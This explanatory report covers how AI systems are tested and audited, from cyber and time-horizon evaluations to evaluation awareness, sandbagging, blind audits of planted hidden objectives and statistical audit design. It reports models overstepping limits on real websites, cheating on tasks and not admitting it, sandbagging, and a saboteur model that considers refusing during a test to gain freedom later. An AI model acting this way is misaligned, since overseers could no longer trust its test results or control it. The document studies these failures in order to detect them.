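Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish. This is harmless if the equipment broke down, but it makes the success rate look too high if the model got stuck.

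The test conditions limit what the bank can infer about its own network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, whereas a bank has staff who watch for intruders and can cut them off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Still, the models needed no human help, and AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

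The test has also become much less useful for comparing stronger models. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

### Time horizons

METR measures a more general capability, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by itself. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates one:

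1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. Researchers choose a scaffold and fix obvious problems using a small set of tasks.
3. The agent attempts each task in a separate, larger set six times.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve to the results.

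The curve has this form:

Pr[success] = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the agent would succeed on 20% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour.

A horizon of four hours refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are often several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks close to its horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

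*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it considers measurements above 16 hours on the older set unreliable.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise at the top of the range. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). One reason is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). Analysis choices also affect the estimates more as models fail fewer tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons fell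 by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

The trend in time horizons is steadier than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the trend depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

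A time horizon measures danger only indirectly. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The 50% success level may not fit the threat either. An attacker who can retry could use a model that succeeds one time in 20, so the relevant horizon would be longer. A bank that needs its assistant to process payments without mistakes would want the 99% horizon, which METR doesn't report because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

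### A trial with novices

A model that cannot do something alone might still help a person do it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

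So few people completed the tasks that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and 6 points would nearly double the completion rate. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. It did not test people with laboratory training.

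It is even weaker evidence about later models. METR estimated a time horizon on software tasks of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. Software horizons don't measure laboratory help, and a lack of manual skill may hold novices back however good the advice becomes. But a developer would need a new trial to find out whether later models help novices more, and could use the old result as its baseline.

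### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest way to measure a model's propensities is with a questionnaire, because the items are simple to write, run and score. Each item describes a situation and has the model choose or judge an action. In one item from the benchmark TrustLLM, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

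Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers do not capture the safety of AI agents. To infer how an agent will behave from a questionnaire, an evaluator has to assume that the answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, and that behaviour in the situations described carries over to other real ones. The paper concentrates on the first assumption and gives four reasons to doubt it, which also apply to the bank's assistant:

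- Inputs: a questionnaire might state that a caller claims to be a customer's daughter and wants to know his balance. The real assistant would have a long email thread, the customer's file and several policy documents, none of which points out that privacy is at stake.
- Outputs: the questionnaire offers two or three answers. The assistant can combine many small actions, such as adding a contact address and later sending a statement to it, each of which looks harmless.
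- Interaction: the assistant sees the result of each action and adapts, while a questionnaire usually ends after one answer.
- Internal processing: a scaffold adds memory and planning, which can change what the model does next.

Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In one experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Questionnaires are also a problem because their wording can change a model's answers. If a model gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be wrong about what it would do.

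However, most of this evidence compares how models refuse requests in a chat with how they act as agents, rather than comparing questionnaire scores with behaviour. It shows that chat results can make an agent look too safe, but a questionnaire that overrated every model's safety by the same amount could still rank the models correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open, and they accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in chat. Some questionnaires are meant only to measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgements.

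Tests of agents have to generalise too. A test with one scaffold may not predict an agent's behaviour in another, and a model's developer does not control most of the scaffolds its customers build. The bank has an advantage because it can test the one scaffold it uses. Tests of agents also cost more, so they cover fewer situations.

Neither side can settle the matter by argument, but an evaluator can test it. The evaluator can take models known to have a bad propensity, either because someone trained it into them or because they have already shown it in use, and check whether the assessment detects it across different scaffolds and situations. Bloom's developers did something similar with their ten planted habits. If a questionnaire identified an assistant that reliably gives in to impatient managers, the bank could give the questionnaire some weight. Until then, a questionnaire is better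 used to find topics for an agent test than to replace one.

### Watching an agent act

An agent test gives the model tools, a goal and an opportunity to misbehave. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes simulations in which the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects.

Like the scores from Petri, the 29.2% rate at which GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects applies only to the scenarios tested. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what the instructions asked for, whether the model could have reached its goal honestly, and how much harder that would have been. If the bank's assistant skips the second signature in 6 of 20 runs when a manager orders it to, and in none when the manager only mentions being in a hurry, the bank should report the two rates separately.

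A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. Even if the model has not recognised the test, a safe score can come from filters around the model rather than the model itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn that safety training may only suppress dangerous outputs, which further training can easily bring back. To make its own decision, the bank should therefore test the whole assistant, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the filters.

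### Red-teaming as a search

If a red-team tester gets a bank's AI assistant to reveal a customer's file, and can do it again, the bank knows that the failure is possible with that version of the assistant, its tools and the tester's approach.

A search that finds no failures proves much less. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular failure, a team that makes 200 independent attempts will miss it 67% of the time, and needs about 1,500 attempts to cut that to 5%. If nobody on the team has thought of the right approach, the chance of finding the failure is zero and more attempts of the same kind won't help, so the zero-failure bound covers only attempts like those the team made.

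Effort can reverse a result. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. Had AISI stopped every run after ten, it would have recorded at most six successes instead of 12. A report that a search found nothing is therefore hard to use unless it includes the time, money and number of attempts. The bank's red team might report its work like this:

| Route to a customer's file | Attempts | Tester hours | Distinct failures |
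|---|---|---|---|
| Caller claims to be a relative | 400 | 30 | 9 |
| Instructions hidden in a letter | 250 | 25 | 7 |
| Staff member asks for a file without a reason | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Telephone calls | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

A reader who saw only the total of 16 failures would not know that the search in the third row was short and that there was none in the fourth. The report should also give the version of the assistant, the testers' experience and when they found each failure. If the testers were still finding new failures in the last few hours, they probably stopped too early.

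Two teams that test a system separately can compare their results to estimate how many failures they both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 failures and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found, for 16 different failures in all. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it may have found about half of all failures. That suggests a total of 20, with four still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy failures first.

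### When the test does harm

An agent that can act in a realistic test may also act outside it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

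In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, and the incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's coverage in October 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's report on a breach of its own infrastructure on July 19, during tests called ExploitGym.

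Cutting off an agent's internet access makes tests safer but less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web may perform worse without it, which weakens a capability evaluation. It may also notice that something is missing, which weakens a propensity evaluation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that current tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous. They suggest giving agents goals that are unlikely to cause serious harm, confining them to environments where harm is difficult, and removing incentives for the worst actions.

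The bank could copy its systems, fill them with invented customers and replace the payment network with a program that returns believable confirmations. Outgoing emails would go to a mailbox only the testers can read. The bank should also check the copy for working passwords and live connections before the first run, because an assistant that is good at getting around restrictions may find them before the testers do.

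## Finding behaviour that tests do not show

Even with a careful copy of its systems, the bank can observe only what the assistant does during a test. Suppose the assistant would skip the second signature on a transfer, but only when it detects no sign of a test. In 3,000 trials it asks for the signature every time, just as an assistant with no such tendency would.

Bayes' rule gives the value of that record as evidence:

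odds after the test = odds before × Pr[record | hidden tendency] / Pr[record | no hidden tendency]

If the assistant always recognises the test, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. A bank that began with a 10% suspicion still has it after 3,000 trials or 3 million. The 3/n rule does not help, because it holds only if the assistant behaves the same way in use as in the trials.

The bank may still catch the assistant skipping the signature if the assistant fails to recognise some of the trials. If it fails to recognise 1% of them and skips the signature in all of those, the probability that all 3,000 trials come back clean is less than one in a trillion. If it skips the signature in only one in 100 of the trials it fails to recognise, the probability is 74%. Both figures assume that recognising one trial does not change the assistant's chance of recognising another. This may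 not hold if every invented customer has an account number in the same odd format, because the assistant could then recognise all the trials or none.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. Only the last of these distorts a result, but it is also the hardest to observe. Researchers measure awareness in three ways:

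- Asking the model: they show it a conversation and ask whether it was a test. The question itself may prompt the model to notice, so the answer does not reveal what the model recognised during the original conversation.
- Reading its reasoning: a model judge searches the written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This misses any recognition that the model does not write down.
- Reading its internal activity: a program looks for signs of recognition in the numbers the model computes, called activations. This requires white-box access.

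The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days to check whether it would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the results.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
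|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was much less aware of tests than Opus 4.5. The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% may overstate how much awareness increased, because a model can recognise more tests simply by calling more conversations tests, including real ones. The paired question avoids this problem because guessing always scores 50%. On that question, the improvement was smaller, from 72% to 80%.

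AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, but warned that the model might behave differently given a real opportunity. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial new experiments. It gave no formal assessment. Apollo's observation is compatible with AISI's 2.3% because the rate depends on the scenarios. In a later round of tests that included Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

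Written reasoning does not fully reveal other behaviour either. Every model that AISI has tested for cheating on tasks has tried to cheat. The models often did not reason about it beforehand, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Looking for unspoken awareness

The simplest tool for reading a model's internal activity is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to separate two kinds of text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to six models, and in each model the best probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

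Such a result shows that the activations differ between the two sets of prompts, but not that the model recognised any particular prompt as a test. The model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a real user's odd request for a test. To check a tool properly, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, that labels its answer with a section sign (§) when it recognises a test but seldom mentions the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in almost every answer on two benchmarks of exam-style questions and in about 15% of real chats. When the instructions stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1%.

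The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes and two newer tools, the Jacobian Lens and an activation oracle. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the model believes it is being evaluated. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each tool on four sets of prompts.

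| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real chats) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool was reliable on all four. Even these figures are inflated, because the researchers used the same data to pick the best of many versions. The BBH results are also weak evidence, because the prompts open in one of two ways, and the opening alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56.

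The study used one model, and the section sign mostly followed exam-like wording. In two sets of agentic tasks, it appeared in at most 6.3% of answers, even when the instructions announced an evaluation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about awareness in the agent tests that matter most to the bank. The researchers fitted the tools to the original Qwen model, which may have put the tools at a disadvantage, but someone auditing an ordinary model would have no section sign to fit them to.

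### How much awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. Researchers recorded the model's activations for a statement that it was being tested and for a matching statement that it was having a conversation. They then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activations while it worked. As a control, they did the same with unrelated pairs of statements, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

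In automated audits, suppressing awareness in this way moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The rate was higher than for the unmodified Opus 4.5 but lower than for Sonnet 4.5. Three other ways of defining the difference had much smaller effects. In scenarios where the model could commit blackmail, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

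One interpretation is that Opus 4.6 would help with misuse somewhat more often in real use than in tests. Another, offered by Anthropic, is that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real customers. The results near zero are also less reassuring than they look, because in the blackmail scenario an activation oracle still found fairly frequent signs of unspoken awareness after the intervention. That finding should be treated with caution, however, given how such oracles performed in Donnelly and colleagues' study.

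The size of the effect varied in other experiments, two of which Donnelly and colleagues cite in a review of this work. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal sense of being in a test and found that safety behaviour shifted by different amounts, and in different directions, from model to model. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about a test to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and saw at most small changes in the answers.

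Part of the disagreement may come from treating awareness as a single trait. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of results was statistically significant. A vendor's low score on one measure of awareness is therefore weak evidence about its scores on the others, and the bank has no standard correction to apply to a safety score.

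### Hidden abilities

A model can also hide an ability by sandbagging in a capability evaluation. A developer might then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for this in two ways. First, a model judge read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. Second, researchers looked for abilities that had appeared in one version of the model during training and faded in a later one. Of about 200 tasks, eight showed a clear drop:

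- On three, later versions refused to answer, while a version without refusal training scored highly.
- On two, scores were already close to the maximum.
- On one, the drop disappeared when the model had room for longer work.
- On the other two, Anthropic suspected harmless variation but did not fully understand the cause.

The second check can detect only sandbagging that starts partway through training. If a model had underperformed from the first version tested, its scores would not have dropped. Anthropic concedes that both checks could easily miss subtle, unspoken sandbagging.

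*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise in which investigators tried to tell models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, from honest ones. They classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could train the models. Training on one correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too.

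### Testing the auditors

When an audit of an ordinary model finds no problems, the model may be safe or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors by training a behaviour into a model and seeing whether they can find it without being told what it is. Bloom's developers similarly planted ten unusual habits, but they told Bloom which habit to look for, and an auditor usually doesn't have that information.

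In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind audit of a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it earned its training rewards. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite the audit in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* as evidence for interpretability tools, because the teams that had them did much better than a team without access to the data. But there were only four teams, and they also differed in data access, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed.

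#### AuditBench

Human audits are slow, and nobody can repeat one after learning the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and usually does not disclose it. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The investigator questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses. A model judge counts the audit as a success if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

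The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool has a second AI model write the beginnings of many different texts, which the audited model then continues outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also had a second model write varied prompts. None of the three needs access to the audited model's internals.

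White-box tools did worse. On the group of models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models most resistant to confessing, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. One tool, which adjusts activations to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

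The best tool's 58.0% average combines very different success rates. It succeeded about 85% of the time on the half of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which implies only about 31% on the half that had learned from example conversations. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The investigator sometimes had good evidence and still reached the wrong answer. It did not use the basic text-completion tool at all in two thirds of the audits where it was available. When given summaries of Petri conversations, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own and did slightly worse than with chat alone. In another case, the model faked solutions to impossible tasks, and a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming problems, which was directly relevant. The investigator still asked general questions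 about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the same tools.

These rates determine how much a clean audit should lower suspicion. The bank in the earlier example started with a 10% suspicion. If its auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers that suspicion to about 4.5% when the auditor finds 58% of hidden behaviours, but only to 8% when the auditor finds 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group.

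The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often the investigator finds one, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that develop in ordinary training, because narrow training leaves recognisable traces in a model.

#### Three saboteurs and two benign models

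*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's blind test of its own audits, which used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three would sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. Anthropic used its internal version of Petri to investigate all five, and a researcher who normally works on such audits had two hours to review the results.

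The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin flips would do one time in 32. They put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, though the benign models also raised some suspicion.

The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two saboteurs left it out, and those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. All five models behaved erratically often enough to hide a few serious incidents. The researcher found these incidents by reading the conversations with the highest scores. This gives the bank a practical reason to have staff read the worst transcripts even when the averages look good.

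In one conversation, an employee demanded that a saboteur model release another AI model without permission. The saboteur checked the policy, found that the employee had no such authority and refused, as a safe model should. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might win it more freedom later. An auditor who saw only its actions would have counted the refusal in its favour.

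The test was deliberately easy. The researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide their actions or recognise tests, and the sabotage also spread to coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audits would probably catch a current Claude model that openly sabotaged the company, but the result does not extend to a model that waits until nobody is checking.

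### Evidence of absence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and safety frameworks increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide. In their view, such tests can check limits on bias and specified kinds of robustness, and can show that a capability is present. But they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides such a property produces the same test results as a model without it.

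The claim about bias holds well for the loan screener because the bank can test it on real applications. These have the same form as future ones, so nothing marks them as a test. The claim holds less well for the assistant. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this bias between groups through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on some of these models when it used a tool that has the model write the user's messages. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator could see that the user's employer was the detail to vary.

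Claims of robustness need a similar qualification, because failed attacks do not rule out a weakness. A successful run proves that a model has a capability, but a failed run is poor evidence that it lacks one, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The useful distinction for any property is therefore between showing that something is present and showing that it is absent. Bias in the screener is easier to check mainly because the bank knows which groups to compare and can sample the relevant cases.

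Seth and Sankarapu are right that good behaviour cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective. But behavioural methods still found many of the planted objectives, so a clean result from them is informative. Defenders of behavioural testing add that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and probabilities rather than proof. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nobody has a comparable account of advanced AI.

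#### Whether internal evidence can fill the gap

Seth and Sankarapu do not think interpretability is ready to replace testing, but they cite a study in which linear probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Donnelly and colleagues got far weaker results, with medians between 0.63 and 0.72 for their best tools. AuditBench found white-box tools less useful than good prompting.

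The three studies addressed different questions. In the successful one, the researchers knew what kind of deception they were looking for. AuditBench's investigator first had to find out what the behaviour was, and had no white-box probe built for it. Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect when a model recognised a test, which need not involve deception.

Work on deception probes supports this explanation. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The choice of instructions used to build the probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They recommend deciding which threat matters and building a probe for it.

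Probes can also tend to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, which gives them an AUC below 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which further training of four models reduced the average AUC of deception probes to 0.376 on unfamiliar material. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only to cooperative contexts scored close to zero, and probes fitted to a mixture of cooperative and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The activations contained the information the probes needed, but finding it required examples of the deception, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective does not have.

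When the behaviour is rare, even the successful probes would, like a model judge, raise far more false alarms than true ones. If the assistant deceived customers in 1 of 100,000 conversations, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence, and an outside examiner tries to reproduce each one:

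1. A probe must predict the property on new cases with an AUC of at least 0.95.
2. Changing the activity of particular components must change the behaviour substantially, which tests whether they help cause it.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the relevant mechanism emerged during that training.

The examiner would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. None of the tools in Donnelly and colleagues' table would come close to meeting the first threshold. The first two kinds of evidence are feasible in secure conditions for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest ones. A developer could also train a model to produce tidy internal evidence that is only weakly related to how it behaves in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists false confidence from partial understanding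 among the risks of relying on interpretability.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone, or if trials showed that internal evidence was no better at separating safe models from deceptive ones. AuditBench's results are some evidence against their view on the second point, although it did not test their three kinds of evidence together. If the trials fail, Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to ask developers to support narrower claims.

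The vendor could not have established that the assistant has no hidden objectives, so instead of seeking that assurance, the bank can ask how many planted behaviours the vendor's auditors found in a blind test, how many clean models they wrongly flagged, and whether any of the models with planted behaviours acted differently when they recognised a test.

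## Independent audits

If the bank asks the vendor those questions, it still depends on what the vendor says about its own auditors. An independent audit would give the bank more to rely on. In a sound audit, nobody can change the limit after seeing the result, the examiner does not answer to the people who built the system, others can check the record, and a failure has consequences.

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's management and quality control. A technology-oriented audit of the bank's screener would measure its approval gap, while a process-oriented audit would check who at the bank signs off new versions. The bank needs both because it may replace a fair screener next month, and careful staff can still approve an unfair one.

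Older kinds of audit show what can go wrong. Food safety audits have reduced the risk of incidents but not eliminated it, and safety audits in general can become box-ticking that makes people feel safer than they are. Michael Power, who studied financial auditing in the 1990s, called it a "ritual of verification" that mainly provides comfort.

### From scope to publication

Suppose the bank hires an audit firm to examine the loan screener.

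1. Scope: the bank and the auditor agree in writing which version of the screener and which year's decisions to examine, and fix the limit of 10 percentage points on the approval gap. They decide to count the screener's recommendations rather than final decisions, because loan officers sometimes overrule it.
2. Access: the auditor receives the recommendations and each applicant's recorded sex, may submit invented applications, and may interview loan officers.
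3. Evidence: the bank supplies 16,000 cases, half from men and half from women, with a gap of 8 points. The auditor compares this total with the bank's loan ledger, which lists 20,000. The missing 4,000 applicants, also half men and half women, applied on paper at branches, and among them the gap is 25 points.
4. Finding: over all 20,000 cases the gap is 11.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10.0 to 12.8. The auditor reports that the screener exceeds the limit and that the reason for the worse results on paper applications is still unknown.
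5. Response: the bank checks the draft for factual errors, makes a manager responsible for the repair and sets a date. The auditor then tests the repaired screener on new applications.
6. Publication: the auditor publishes the method, the finding, the bank's reply and a list of anything the bank refused to show.

The screener would have passed a test on the 16,000 cases alone. The auditor found the problem by checking the data against a record that the screener's developers had not prepared. The contract should also specify what happens if the screener fails, for example that loan officers decide all paper applications until it passes, because the bank could otherwise publish the report and change nothing.

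### Audits as hypothesis tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let g(h) be the amount by which screener h exceeds the limit, here its true approval gap minus 10 points. The screener complies if g(h) ≤ 0. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough:

- Presumption of compliance: g(h) ≤ 0 until the evidence shows a violation.
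- Presumption of non-compliance: g(h) > 0 until the evidence shows compliance.

The choice settles who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly abandoning the presumption, and the approval rates are close to those in the bank's original test, the measured gap has to meet these thresholds:

| Applicants in each group | Gap needed to prove a violation | Gap needed to prove compliance |
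|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 21 points | No gap is small enough |
| 1,000 | Above 13.6 points | Below 6.4 points |
| 10,000 | Above 11.1 points | Below 8.9 points |

The bank's original result, a 7-point gap with 1,000 applicants in each group, would therefore pass under a presumption of compliance and fail under a presumption of non-compliance.

The presumption also affects how much evidence a company has reason to supply. Under a presumption of compliance, a screener with a true gap of 15 points would fail about 74% of audits with 1,000 applicants in each group, but only 18% of audits with 100. A bank that wanted to hide such a gap would therefore do best to hand over as little data as possible. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the bank could never pass with only 100 applicants in each group, so it would look for more data.

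The thresholds also depend on the auditor's assumptions about how the evidence arose. The calculations above treat the applicants as a random sample. If the bank chose which months to hand over, that assumption is false and the 5% risk means little. Repeating an audit on the same data also invalidates the usual guarantees. Even with fresh data, a system exactly at the limit would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten yearly audits.

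Presuming that a company complies seems reasonable when the auditor can demand data and a failed audit brings a fine. The case for making the company prove compliance is stronger when it controls the evidence and a mistake could do serious harm.

### What each kind of access can establish

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished system. Data, code and design documents are not enough to determine how it will behave, because developers can train very different models from the same data or with the same procedure. Query access also lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen, reuse a test after the developer changes the model's design, and work without seeing trade secrets.

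| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (black-box) | What the system does on inputs the auditor chooses | Why it does so, and what its developers intended |
| Weights and internal activity (white-box) | Failures that queries would probably miss, and some of their causes | How people use and supervise the system |
| Training data | Which groups are missing and which labels look biased | How the trained model behaves |
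| Training procedure and other records | What the developers rewarded, tested and knew | Whether the running system matches the records |

Facebook's news feed illustrates how documents can help auditors. Around 2017, one of the feed's objectives gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. An auditor who read the training procedure could have challenged the weighting much earlier, but would have had to observe the feed to see its effect.

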